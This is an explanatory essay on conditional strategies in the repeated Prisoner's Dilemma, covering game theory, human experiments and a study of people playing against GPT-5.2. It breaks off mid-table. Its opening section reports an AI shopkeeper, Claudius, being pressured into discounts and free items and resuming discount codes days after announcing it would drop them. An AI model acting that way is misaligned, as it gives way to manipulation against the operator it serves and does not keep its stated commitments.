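# Conditional strategies in repeated cooperation between people and AI agents

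## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and how conditional strategies support cooperation

When two parties expect to meet again, each can make its cooperation depend on the other's. For example, a supplier who delivers late loses the next order, and a customer who never pays loses credit. Game theorists call this a conditional strategy, meaning a rule that bases a player's next move on what has happened so far. Such rules can keep self-interested people cooperating without a court or boss enforcing it. People now also deal repeatedly with AI agents, which are computer systems that make decisions and act on them with little supervision.

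In 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers over the office chat service. Employees soon found that it gave way under pressure. They persuaded it to issue discount codes and then to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away a few items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered a staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff, it announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

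A human shopkeeper would probably have turned away the worst of these customers eventually, and the customers would have known it. Claudius gave them little reason to expect that. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models and better tools came with healthier profits in the shop's second phase, but staff kept finding new tricks. The company suspects that much of the trouble came from training the models to be helpful, which left them doing business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Some of Walmart's suppliers have more at stake when they negotiate with a machine. CWI's *Negotiating with a robot* describes how the retailer uses a chatbot to agree deals with them for things like shopping carts and office supplies.

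People might treat such an agent as they treat one another, cooperating for as long as it cooperates and withdrawing when it stops. They might instead exploit it as much as they can, or be generous to it whatever it does. The office shop can't show which, because the staff were partly joking and nobody had defined what counted as cooperation. Economists therefore have people play a game in which the payoffs are fixed and every move is recorded.

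### One round, and then another

The game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, at the same moment, to cooperate or to defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had people play it against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for these points (the person's come first):

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
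|---|---|---|
| Person cooperates | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| Person defects | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

In a single round, defecting earns 37 instead of 30 if the partner cooperates, and 17 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defecting is better either way, so two players who both see this earn 17 each, when they could have earned 30 each by cooperating.

The four payoffs have customary letters. T, the temptation to defect on a cooperator, is 37; R, the reward for joint cooperation, is 30; P, the punishment for joint defection, is 17; and S, the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone, is 0. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if T > R > P > S. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) explains that researchers often also require 2R > T + S, so that the players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Here 2R is 60 and T + S is 37.

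Repeating the game changes the incentives, but not if everyone knows when it will stop. Say that both players know there will be exactly ten rounds. In the tenth nobody can retaliate afterwards, so both defect. But then nothing that happens in the ninth can affect the tenth, so both defect there too, and the argument runs all the way back to the first round. With a fixed end, constant defection is the only equilibrium, as Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, point out. (They add that real people often cooperate anyway when the known number of rounds is large.)

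Experimenters avoid this by ending the game at random. After each round, the same two players continue to another with a fixed probability δ, called the continuation probability. Anwar and Georgalos set δ at 0.8. A series of rounds with the same partner is called a supergame, and with δ = 0.8 it lasts 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 rounds on average. In any round, the players can expect four more to follow, so there is never a known last round to reason back from. Each participant played seven supergames, and the experimenters paid for one of them, drawn at random, at 8 pence a point.

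### Five strategies

A strategy for the repeated game has to specify a move for every history that might arise. There are infinitely many, but a handful come up again and again:

- Always cooperate (ALLC) and always defect (ALLD) are unconditional. The partner's conduct makes no difference to them.
- Grim Trigger (GRIM): cooperate until anyone defects, then defect for the rest of the supergame.
- Tit-for-Tat (TFT): cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move.
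- Win-stay lose-shift (WSLS): cooperate first, then cooperate only if both players made the same move in the last round.

When any two of the four strategies that begin with cooperation play each other, both players cooperate in all five rounds and earn 150 points each, so an observer cannot tell which strategy either is using. The differences appear only after someone defects. The table shows five rounds of each strategy against two partners, one who always defects and one who defects only in round 2, regardless of the other player's moves. C is cooperation, D is defection, and the strategy's points are listed before the partner's.

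| Strategy | Moves against ALLD | Points | Moves against a partner who defects only in round 2 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | C C C C C | 0, 185 | C C C C C | 120, 157 |
| ALLD | D D D D D | 85, 85 | D D D D D | 165, 17 |
| GRIM | C D D D D | 68, 105 | C C D D D | 141, 67 |
| TFT | C D D D D | 68, 105 | C C D C C | 127, 127 |
| WSLS | C D C D C | 34, 145 | C C D D D | 141, 67 |

Against a steady defector, GRIM and TFT both lose the first round and then defect. They differ only if the partner returns to cooperating. A TFT player then cooperates again one round later, while a GRIM player never does, which makes GRIM the strictest of these rules and a poor one when players sometimes defect by mistake. A WSLS player cooperates again after a round in which both players defect, so a steady defector can exploit it every other round. But against a partner who defects once and then keeps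 cooperating, WSLS makes exactly the same moves as GRIM. Different strategies often fit the same short record of play, so researchers have to infer strategies statistically.

### When Grim Trigger makes cooperation pay

Take a player whose partner follows GRIM. If the player cooperates throughout, every round brings R. A round that the supergame reaches only with probability δ counts for δ times its payoff, the one after that for δ² times, and so on, so the expected total is

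R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ) = 30/0.2 = 150.

If the player defects from the start, the first round brings T and every later round P, because the partner never cooperates again:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ) = 37 + 68 = 105.

Cooperating earns an average of 45 points more than defecting, or £3.60 at the experiment's rate. The defector gains 7 points once (37 instead of 30) but then loses 13 in each later round (17 instead of 30), which adds up to 52 points over an average of four later rounds.

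How low could δ go before the temptation wins? Cooperation pays if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 7/20 = 0.35.

The experiment's continuation probability of 0.8 is far above this threshold. Waiting to defect later does not help either, because the chance of another round is the same after every round. A player who has cooperated six times faces the same calculation in the seventh round as in the first.

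A threat of permanent defection works only if the other player believes it, and carrying it out also hurts the player who made it. GRIM's threat is credible because once someone has defected, each player expects the other to defect from then on. Cooperating alone would earn 0 instead of 17, so defecting is each player's best move. A pair of GRIM strategies is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. It remains an equilibrium after any history of play, a property game theorists call subgame perfection.

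At these payoffs, GRIM is harsher than it needs to be, because TFT also deters defection. Permanent defection against a TFT player brings an expected 105 points, as it does against GRIM. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation brings 37, then 0, then 30 a round, for an expected total of 133. Both totals are below the 150 expected from cooperating throughout. WSLS is a weaker deterrent because its player keeps returning to cooperation, and it makes cooperation worthwhile only if δ is at least 7/13, about 0.54. ALLC gives a self-interested player no reason to cooperate, since defecting throughout brings an expected 185 points, 35 more than cooperating.

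### Why defection survives

Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, at any continuation probability. If a player is sure that the partner will always defect, cooperating in any round loses the player 17 points and doesn't change what the partner does later. The best reply is therefore to defect every time, and the same is true for the partner. At a continuation probability of 0.8, two players who always defect earn 85 points each, while two GRIM players would earn 150 each.

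There are many equilibria besides these two. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, gave the general argument, which has the same form as GRIM. Take any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the one-round game. The players do their part in it until somebody deviates, then play the one-round equilibrium forever. If they care enough about the future, no one gains by deviating. This is one version of the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew the basic result long before anyone published it. The classical version covers every feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on that player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this payoff is P, since a player who keeps defecting never gets less than 17.

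The theorem allows some strange arrangements. For example, two players could take turns defecting while the other cooperates, for an average of 18.5 points a round. That is barely better than constant defection, yet at these payoffs the threat of GRIM can sustain it once δ reaches 0.85. The economist Jean Tirole, quoted by Dal Bó and Fréchette, called this multiplicity of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". The theorem is close to useless for predicting what two people will do, but it establishes that cooperation is possible and that whether it happens depends on what each player expects of the other.

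### How much trust cooperation needs

Economists have a way of putting a number on those expectations. Strip the problem down to two possible partners, one who plays GRIM and one who always defects, and let p be the player's estimate of the chance of meeting the first. The player then chooses between the same two strategies:

| | Partner plays GRIM | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays GRIM | 150 | 68 |
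| Player always defects | 105 | 85 |

Starting with cooperation gains 45 points if the partner turns out to play GRIM. It loses 17 if the partner is a defector, all of it in the first round, because from the second round on the player defects either way. So cooperating is worthwhile if 45p ≥ 17(1 − p), which gives

p ≥ 17/62 = 0.274.

This number is the basin of attraction of defection, the lowest probability of meeting a Grim Trigger player, rather than one who always defects, that makes cooperating worthwhile. A player who thinks the chance of a Grim Trigger partner is slightly above one in four should cooperate. (A March 2026 version of the paper by Anwar and Georgalos gives 0.4 because it uses the wrong value for the loss from cooperating with a defector.) The basin shrinks as the expected length of the game grows. With the same payoffs, it is 0.74 at δ = 0.5 and 0.13 at δ = 0.9. At the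 threshold of δ = 0.35 it is 1, so only a player certain that the partner plays Grim Trigger avoids an expected loss by cooperating.

This number predicts what people do fairly well, though not perfectly. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and more than 157,000 choices. By the seventh supergame, 49% of first moves were cooperative in games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, and 14% where it could not. In their earlier experiment, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, cooperation also fell to low levels with experience wherever it could not be an equilibrium. Dividing the pooled games by whether the basin is at most one half separates them slightly better. When it is, cooperating is a best reply to a partner equally likely to play GRIM or to defect. The cooperation rate was 56% in these games and 16% in the rest.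 Even so, some games in the favourable group had little cooperation, and rates were high only where the basin was very small. By this measure, the game with GPT-5.2 favours cooperation but does not guarantee it.

Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, provide more direct evidence that expectations drive cooperation. They took a repeated dilemma in which ongoing cooperation was below 1% and let participants exchange free-form messages before the first round. Initial cooperation reached 95% and ongoing cooperation 80%, although the payoffs stayed the same. When they changed the continuation probability so that cooperation was only just an equilibrium, talking did not lead to successful cooperation. It seems that people can use messages to learn which equilibrium they are heading for, but that messages can't make up for a missing incentive.

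The basin sets GRIM against ALLD, so it accounts only for the risk that the partner will defect. With a machine, the possibility that the partner will cooperate no matter what also matters a good deal. Someone who has watched an AI shopkeeper give away tungsten cubes may expect this. If the partner plays either GRIM or ALLC, a player who wants only points does better by defecting throughout than by cooperating, unless the chance of GRIM is at least 35/80, or about 0.44. For these incentives to support cooperation, people therefore have to expect the agent's cooperation to be conditional, not just expect it to cooperate.

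### An AI agent as the partner

Whether an AI agent can cooperate conditionally depends on its policy, the mapping from situations to actions that training has given it. Most current agents are built on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Such an agent consists of the model, instructions and some means of acting, such as a web search tool, a price list to edit or a button for cooperating.

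An AI agent's weights normally stay fixed during use, but its context changes. The context is the text the model processes before each response, which can include its instructions, the conversation so far and a record of earlier moves. The same weights can therefore produce cooperation after one history and defection after another, which is all a conditional strategy requires. Anwar and Georgalos used a single frozen version of GPT-5.2 throughout their experiment. Its choices depended on the moves made so far and on the chat, where there was one. They reset the model at the start of each supergame, so if a participant defected against the AI in one supergame, the AI had no record of it in the next.

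Outside the laboratory, an agent's memory is less reliable. Anthropic had to give its AI shopkeeper a note-keeping tool because the shop's full history would not fit in the model's context. Luna, an agent that manages a San Francisco store and also runs on Claude models, had a worker who came late to 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna warned the worker repeatedly and then recommended dismissal, which humans reviewed and carried out. This looks like a conditional strategy, and a more patient one than Grim Trigger. But *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote, and someone first had to remind it.

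## Which strategies people use with other people

How far people hold each other to conditional rules is a useful baseline for studying whether they do the same with AI agents. Thousands of students have played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for money, and experimenters have a complete record of their moves but not of their reasons. Someone who defects in round 4 might be punishing an earlier defection, testing whether the partner will retaliate, or pressing the wrong button. Researchers therefore either estimate strategies from the moves or make people commit to a strategy before play begins.

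### Estimating strategies from moves

Dal Bó and Fréchette developed the usual method, strategy frequency estimation, for their 2011 experiment. It starts with a list of candidate strategies. Theirs had six: ALLC, ALLD, GRIM, TFT, WSLS and a rule that punishes a defection for two rounds and then cooperates again. Lists have since grown, and Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) used 25 strategies in *Algorithmic Cooperation*.

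The next ingredient is an error rate. Researchers assume that each player follows one strategy from the list but slips now and then. They write σ for the probability that a move is the one the strategy prescribes. If a player's moves match a strategy in m rounds out of n, the likelihood of those moves under that strategy is

σ^m × (1 − σ)^(n − m).

Suppose σ is 0.95, and a participant plays C C D C C against a partner who defects only in round 2. The five strategies from the previous section then fare as follows. (Each prescription takes the moves made so far as given, which is why WSLS calls for cooperation in round 5, after joint cooperation in round 4.)

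| Strategy | Prescribed moves | Mismatches | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | C C D C C | 0 | 0.774 |
| ALLC | C C C C C | 1 | 0.041 |
| WSLS | C C D D C | 1 | 0.041 |
| GRIM | C C D D D | 2 | 0.002 |
| ALLD | D D D D D | 4 | 0.000006 |

A TFT player is 19 times as likely to make these moves as an ALLC player, and 361 times as likely as a GRIM player.

The last step moves from single players to the population. Let φₖ be the share of players who follow strategy k, and Pᵢ(k) the likelihood of participant i's moves under it. Nobody knows which strategy participant i follows, so the likelihood of the whole record is an average over the list, weighted by the shares. A computer searches for the shares and the σ that make everyone's records most likely when taken together, which means maximising

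Σᵢ ln(Σₖ φₖ Pᵢ(k)).

The estimates give the share of people who use each strategy, such as 60% tit-for-tat (TFT) and 40% always defect (ALLD). Nearly all the information about which cooperative strategies people use comes from what they do after a defection.

### Short games

Dal Bó and Fréchette had 266 New York University undergraduates play between 23 and 77 supergames each, with a new partner drawn at random every time. Defecting against a cooperator earned 50 points, joint defection earned 25 and cooperating alone earned 12. The reward for joint cooperation (R) was 32, 40 or 48, and the continuation probability was 1/2 or 3/4, which made six games. They estimated strategies only from supergames that began after 110 rounds of play, when behaviour had probably settled. The table gives the estimated shares in percent, next to the cooperation rate over the whole session.

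| δ | R | Cooperation rate | ALLD | ALLC | GRIM | TFT | WSLS | Two-round punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 10 | 92 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 40 | 18 | 78 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 48 | 35 | 53 | 7 | 0 | 38 | 2 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 32 | 20 | 65 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 40 | 59 | 11 | 30 | 27 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 48 | 76 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 56 | 0 | 24 |

As cooperation becomes more rewarding, people abandon always defect (ALLD), mostly for conditional strategies. ALLD and tit-for-tat (TFT) account for 80% of the data. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), which theorists like because it can recover from a mistake, is rare.

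The evidence for GRIM is weak here too. Its largest estimated share, 27%, has a standard error of 20 percentage points, so the true share could easily be close to zero. In each of the six games, Dal Bó and Fréchette could not reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that everybody used either ALLD or TFT. The 30% share of ALLC in one game is also somewhat doubtful, because a TFT player who seldom meets a defector behaves much like an ALLC player.

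People seem to cooperate mainly for strategic reasons. In the only one of the six games where cooperation could not be an equilibrium (δ = 1/2, R = 32), cooperative opening moves fell from 29% in the first ten rounds of the session to under 6% after 110 rounds, though people who cooperated out of kindness would have had no reason to stop.

### Long games, and how strict people are

With δ at 3/4, a supergame lasts four rounds on average, which leaves players little time to punish defection or restore cooperation afterwards. Kasberger and colleagues wanted human data on longer games to compare with learning algorithms. They recruited 240 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam to play up to 15 supergames with the same payoffs, setting R at 40 or 48 and δ at 0.9 or 0.95, which gave an average length of 10 or 20 rounds.

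People cooperated in 80% to 89% of their moves, and strategies from the Tit-for-Tat and Grim Trigger families made up 83% to 95% of the estimated shares. That looks like strong support for the textbook picture, in which the threat of retaliation keeps everybody honest. But each family includes lenient relatives of the original rule. Tit-for-two-tats (TF2T), for example, defects only after the partner has defected twice in a row. Lenient versions of GRIM put up with one or two rounds of defection and give up for good only after the second or third in a row. The shares look rather different when the originals stand apart from their variants (in percent; strategies with very small shares make up the rest):

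| δ | R | TFT | TFT variants | GRIM | Lenient GRIM | ALLC | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40 | 25 | 28 | 9 | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 48 | 31 | 38 | 0 | 17 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 37 | 46 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 48 | 24 | 21 | 7 | 42 | 0 | 3 |

The estimated share of players using strict GRIM ranges from 0% to 9% and never differs significantly from zero. The strategies that punish a partner's first defection immediately (TFT, strict GRIM and a harsher TFT that punishes twice) together account for only 30% to 46% of players, while lenient strategies account for 43% to 63%. So these participants cooperated conditionally, but about half of them would have let a single defection pass.

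In principle, lenient players can be exploited. Someone who knows their partner follows TF2T can defect every other round without retaliation, gaining T − R each time. That gain is 10 points when R is 40 but only 2 when R is 48, so few people would bother at the higher value. Consistent with this, leniency was somewhat more common at R = 48 (49% and 63%) than at R = 40 (43% and 49%), although the estimates are too rough to put much weight on the difference. Leniency also rarely hurts a player whose partners cooperate in more than four rounds out of five.

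### Strategies people commit to in advance

Estimates of how many people use each strategy depend on which strategies researchers include in their list, so it matters whether people choose the same ones when asked to specify a strategy themselves. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) asked participants to do so, and most of the strategies they chose were always defect (ALLD), tit-for-tat (TFT) or grim trigger (GRIM). When Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated strategies from the moves these choices produced, the estimates matched the chosen strategies fairly well. Having to specify a strategy did not noticeably change how much people cooperated.

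GRIM does better here than in the estimates from Düsseldorf and Potsdam. One reason may be the format. In the main version of the experiment, participants could make their next move depend only on the previous round. Nobody can write TF2T or a lenient GRIM that way, so a participant who wanted to overlook a single defection had to pick something harsher or always cooperate. (Another version did offer a list with more complex strategies.)

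Romero and Rosokha (2017), in *Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, removed that limit. Their participants built strategies out of if-then rules. The "if" part was a sequence of recent moves by both players, of any length the participant chose, and the "then" part was the next move. When several rules fitted the history, the longest one applied. Two rules had no "if" part, one for the opening move and one for any history that no other rule covered. TFT takes four rules in this system and TF2T takes six.

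Each session consisted of 60 supergames with a continuation probability (δ) of 0.95. Participants first chose every move themselves, then wrote rules that suggested moves, which they could override. In the final stage, the experimenters locked the rules and the rules played automatically, so participants could no longer change or override them.

Most of the resulting strategies behaved much like TFT, GRIM or ALLD. But many also included a rule to defect after several rounds of joint cooperation, which standard lists of strategies leave out. Perhaps the players who wrote them hoped to gain from one defection before the game ended. These rules help explain why cooperation fell over the course of a supergame. In simulations, Romero and Rosokha found that the rules lowered cooperation but might not show up in the usual strategy estimates.

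In the game they used, with R at 32 and δ at 0.95, the basin of attraction of defection is only about 0.10, so a player needs very little trust to find cooperation worthwhile. Yet people cooperated only 52% of the time in the data that Kasberger and colleagues compiled for this game from earlier experiments. Sneaky defection may also explain this low rate, because a defection late in a supergame can spoil many rounds that are safe in the basin calculation.

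Another way to avoid relying on a preset list of strategies is to group participants by their behavior. In *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments*, Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022) had 188 people in Brussels play 100 rounds, 92 of them with the same partner throughout and the rest with a new partner every round. They sorted participants by the situations they had met and how they responded, then fitted a statistical model to each group. Among those with a fixed partner, they found groups resembling ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS. The WSLS group conflicts with the economists' estimates, and it is hard to say whether the length of the game or the method of analysis explains the difference. They also found that behavior in the first 25 rounds mostly reflects people learning the game. Most supergames in the economics experiments are shorter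 than that, though participants play many of them.

People who kept the same partner mostly settled into joint cooperation or joint defection, while joint defection was the most common outcome among people who met someone new each round. This is consistent with the idea that cooperation depends on being able to reward and punish the same person later.

### When moves go wrong

So far every player's move has come out as intended. Outside the laboratory, deliveries get lost and people misunderstand each other, and strict rules work badly when such mistakes happen. If each move comes out wrong one time in ten, two GRIM players have a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of getting through a round without a mistake, and only a 35% chance of still cooperating after five rounds.

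If one of two TFT players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates in the round after that, and so on. With the payoffs from the GPT-5.2 experiment, each player then averages 18.5 points a round instead of 30, until another mistake breaks the cycle. Two TF2T players would keep cooperating after a single accidental defection.

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) studied repeated games in which random errors sometimes changed people's intended moves. Participants used a wide variety of strategies. In games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, they cooperated substantially more than in games where it could not, and cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate for a first defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning they tried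 to return to cooperation after punishing.

Groups seem to choose similar strategies. Romero and Rosokha describe an experiment by Cason and Mui in which individuals, or groups deciding by vote, chose from 20 strategies for a game with errors and a continuation probability of 0.875. The most common choices were ALLD, TF2T and a version of GRIM that tolerates one round of defection. Strict GRIM and ordinary TFT were less common.

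Errors surely give people a good reason to be lenient, but the participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam were often lenient even though their moves never went wrong. A long expected future may be enough by itself. With ten or twenty rounds to come, a player loses much less by losing one round to a defector than by losing the whole relationship.

### What people expect from each other

Whether any of these strategies is sensible depends on what the other player is likely to do. Gill and Rosokha (2022), in *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, measured what players expected others to do. At the start of each of 25 supergames, 394 students at Purdue University picked one of ten strategies, which then played on their behalf. In the first and last supergames, they also estimated what share of the other participants had picked each strategy, and earned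 more for more accurate estimates.

Before the students had played anyone but themselves, their average guess matched the actual distribution quite well. Most had chosen a strategy that did well given their own guess, and those who expected more cooperation cooperated more. Their guesses were presumably based on years of dealing with other people. Someone playing an AI agent for the first time has much less experience to draw on.

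Experience then changes what people expect. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, participants were 7 to 34 percentage points more likely, depending on the game, to open with cooperation if their last partner had done so, even though they were now facing someone else. Gill and Rosokha found that students who scored high on a survey measure of trust responded more strongly to cooperation, while those who scored low responded more strongly to defection. By the final supergame, the trusting students cooperated more often and expected more cooperation from others.

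## The view that people hold AI partners to conditional rules

Someone who meets an AI agent for the first time has little experience of how such agents behave, but may have firm ideas about what kind of thing it is. A machine acts on its policy, and presumably feels no guilt about breaking a promise. One view of how people deal with AI partners holds that such ideas lead them to cooperate under guard. They work out that joint cooperation pays, open with it, and rely on the threat of retaliation instead of the machine's goodwill. (Two rival views hold that people exploit machines, or that they respond to a partner's conduct, whatever the partner is.)

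Grim Trigger (GRIM) suits a person who thinks this way. It loses little to a partner that always defects, and it doesn't require guessing why the partner defected. A player might overlook a human partner's first defection because it could have been a slip or a test, and about half of the participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam seem to have been willing to do so. If machines don't slip, a single defection shows what the partner's policy is, so there is little reason to offer a second chance.

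So the view predicts that people will cooperate with AI agents conditionally, using stricter strategies than they use with other people. A record of cooperation should do little to make these strategies more lenient, because a machine that has cooperated for six rounds has shown only that its policy is to cooperate after histories like those.

### Do people reason about the machine?

People seem to think differently when they know their partner is a machine. Bayer and Renou (2024), in *Interacting with Man or Machine*, paired people with other people or with an AI in a reasoning task, and varied how many steps of counterfactual reasoning the task required. People did much better with a human partner on simple problems, but better with the AI on difficult ones. After further experiments with human experts as partners, the researchers concluded that the difference came from knowing that the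 AI reasons correctly, rather than from its being nonhuman.

That result suggests that people adjust their own thinking to what they believe about a partner's competence, as the view requires. But if only competence matters, people should be just as guarded with a human expert, and there is nothing special about machines. The task was also not a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a participant who trusted the partner's logic did not have to worry about its intentions.

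A game in which players do compete provides similar evidence. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students each pick a whole number from 0 to 100 in groups of three. Whoever came closest to two thirds of the group's average won £3. If all three players expect the others to reason this through, each aims below the others, and the only equilibrium is for all of them to pick zero. The students picked 29 on average against other students and 23 against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude. The average fell mostly because more students picked zero, especially those who had reasoned well about strategy in other tasks.

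The students who picked zero explained that they expected the models to reason well and to be cooperative. The expectation of cooperation surprised the researchers, and it doesn't fit the view that people are wary of AI partners. The students were wrong about the reasoning, at least for the models of the time, because both models picked 50. The mistake didn't make them lose, since any number below 50 beats two players who pick 50. People can evidently reason about a machine from beliefs that have little to do with how it behaves.

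Neither study involves repeated cooperation. The evidence on that has come from an experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, and the March 2026 version of their paper strongly supported the view. They found that GRIM was the most common strategy among people who could talk to the AI only before play, and concluded that people approach AI partners with "a defensive mindset" that conversation alone does not relieve. The October 2026 version reports the same results for people who chatted with the AI but comes to a nearly opposite conclusion, that people who can talk in every round tend to reciprocate with a human and to cooperate unconditionally with an AI.

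### Four treatments

The October version covers 234 participants in Lancaster and Birmingham. Each took part in one of four treatments:

- an AI partner and no chat;
- an AI partner and pre-play chat, meaning three minutes of conversation before the first round of each supergame and none afterwards;
- an AI partner and two minutes of chat before every round;
- a human partner and chat before every round.

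The seven supergames had 30 rounds in total. Participants who faced GPT-5.2 knew from the instructions that their partner was an AI chatbot powered by a large language model. The chat was free-form, so people could propose a plan, ask what the partner intended or talk about something else. The participant and partner then chose at the same time. The model had no information about how many supergames the participant would play.

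The table gives participants' own cooperation rates in percent, calculated from the regression estimates that Anwar and Georgalos report.

| Treatment | All rounds | First rounds | Later rounds | Last three supergames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49 | 58 | 46 | 55 |
| AI, pre-play chat | 84 | 92 | 82 | 84 |
| AI, chat every round | 85 | 89 | 83 | 83 |
| Human, chat every round | 76 | 83 | 74 | 80 |

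A participant's own cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which they cooperated, whatever the partner did. Joint cooperation is the share of rounds in which both cooperated, so it cannot exceed the participant's own rate. For example, a participant who defects in the first of five rounds and cooperates in the rest has an own rate of 80%. If the partner plays tit-for-tat (TFT), it retaliates in round 2, and joint cooperation is only 60%.

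The cooperation rate is 35 percentage points higher when players talk once before the game than when they never talk, which is by far the largest difference. Most of that gap is already present in the first round, before anyone has seen their partner move. Talking again before every later round adds less than one point.

In March, Anwar and Georgalos attributed the lack of any further gain to how people see the machine. If people think it follows fixed rules, they have little reason to keep talking to it. The October explanation is that GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least nine supergames out of ten and rarely defected first, so people had little to repair in later conversations. This explanation is simpler, which counts in its favour, because it assumes nothing about what people think of machines. However, the experiment did not test either explanation.

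When people could talk with their partner before every round, they cooperated about 8 points more with GPT-5.2 than with a human. The difference narrowly missed significance at the 5% level (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three supergames.

Without chat, 42% of first moves were defections. This counts against the idea of guarded cooperation, because a GRIM player cooperates on the first move. Many of these people were not using a conditional rule to protect themselves. They also gave up money, since constant defection against a TFT player earns much less than cooperation.

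### The strategies people seemed to use

Anwar and Georgalos used strategy frequency estimation with the same six strategies as Dal Bó and Fréchette in 2011. For the two treatments in which people chatted with GPT-5.2, the estimated shares in percent were:

| Treatment | ALLD | ALLC | TFT | GRIM | WSLS | Two-round punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, pre-play chat | 2 | 14 | 8 | 56 | 12 | 8 |
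| AI, chat every round | 6 | 40 | 0 | 12 | 21 | 21 |

Without chat, the two leading strategies were grim trigger (GRIM), at 40%, and always defect (ALLD). When people chatted with a human before every round, tit-for-tat (TFT) led with 40%, and always cooperate (ALLC) had 15%.

The evidence for this view is strongest in the pre-play treatment, where the four conditional strategies account for 84% of participants. GRIM alone accounts for 56%, about twice the largest share that Dal Bó and Fréchette found with the same list of strategies. GRIM's 40% share without chat is also high by comparison, though their payoffs and continuation probability were different.

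This view fits the evidence worst when people can talk before every round. GRIM's share drops to 12%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the most common strategy is to cooperate whatever the AI does. Conditional strategies still make up about 54%, but with a human partner and the same chat, their share could be as high as 85%. People seem to have been more guarded with each other than with the AI, which is the opposite of what the view predicts.

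Participants who could chat cooperated in most rounds, so Anwar and Georgalos say their estimated shares show only which strategies the play is consistent with. The list also has no lenient strategies. A participant who would have overlooked one defection by GPT-5.2 but not two would have to be classified under another strategy, perhaps ALLC.

### How GPT-5.2 played

The same method gives estimates for the AI's side of the game. TFT describes GPT-5.2 best in every treatment, and GRIM has a sizeable share only with pre-play chat. Anwar and Georgalos suspect that the model favours TFT because texts about game theory mention it so often. For the chat treatments, their March version gives these shares in percent:

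| Treatment | Supergames | ALLC | TFT | GRIM | WSLS | Two-round punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-play chat | All seven | 5 | 47 | 43 | 0 | 5 |
| Pre-play chat | Last three | 15 | 75 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat every round | All seven | 23 | 66 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Chat every round | Last three | 39 | 47 | 0 | 6 | 8 |

With pre-play chat, GRIM's share for GPT-5.2 falls from 43% over all seven supergames to 10% in the last three. But GPT-5.2 can't have learned to be more forgiving, because it was frozen and had no memory of earlier supergames. As Anwar and Georgalos point out, only the participants can have changed. For instance, they may have given the model different histories to respond to, or fewer occasions on which TFT and GRIM players would act differently.

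This check raises doubts about the method. If the estimated share of GRIM can move by 33 points while the player stays the same, a shift of that size among human participants need not mean that they changed their strategies.

### Who defected first

GPT-5.2 almost never defected first without chat, and rarely did so with it. When cooperation broke down, the participant had nearly always defected first. After a defection, GPT-5.2 kept punishing for longer than people did.

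So participants had few chances to carry out a Grim Trigger threat, and it's worth asking how so many of them came to be classified as GRIM players. Some simply cooperated throughout. But there is another route, which has nothing to do with self-defence. GRIM responds to a defection by either player, so it also calls for permanent defection after the player's own. Suppose a participant cooperates for two rounds, then grabs the extra 7 points in round 3 and goes on defecting while a TFT partner retaliates:

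| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's moves | C | C | D | D | D |
| Partner's moves (TFT) | C | C | C | D | D |
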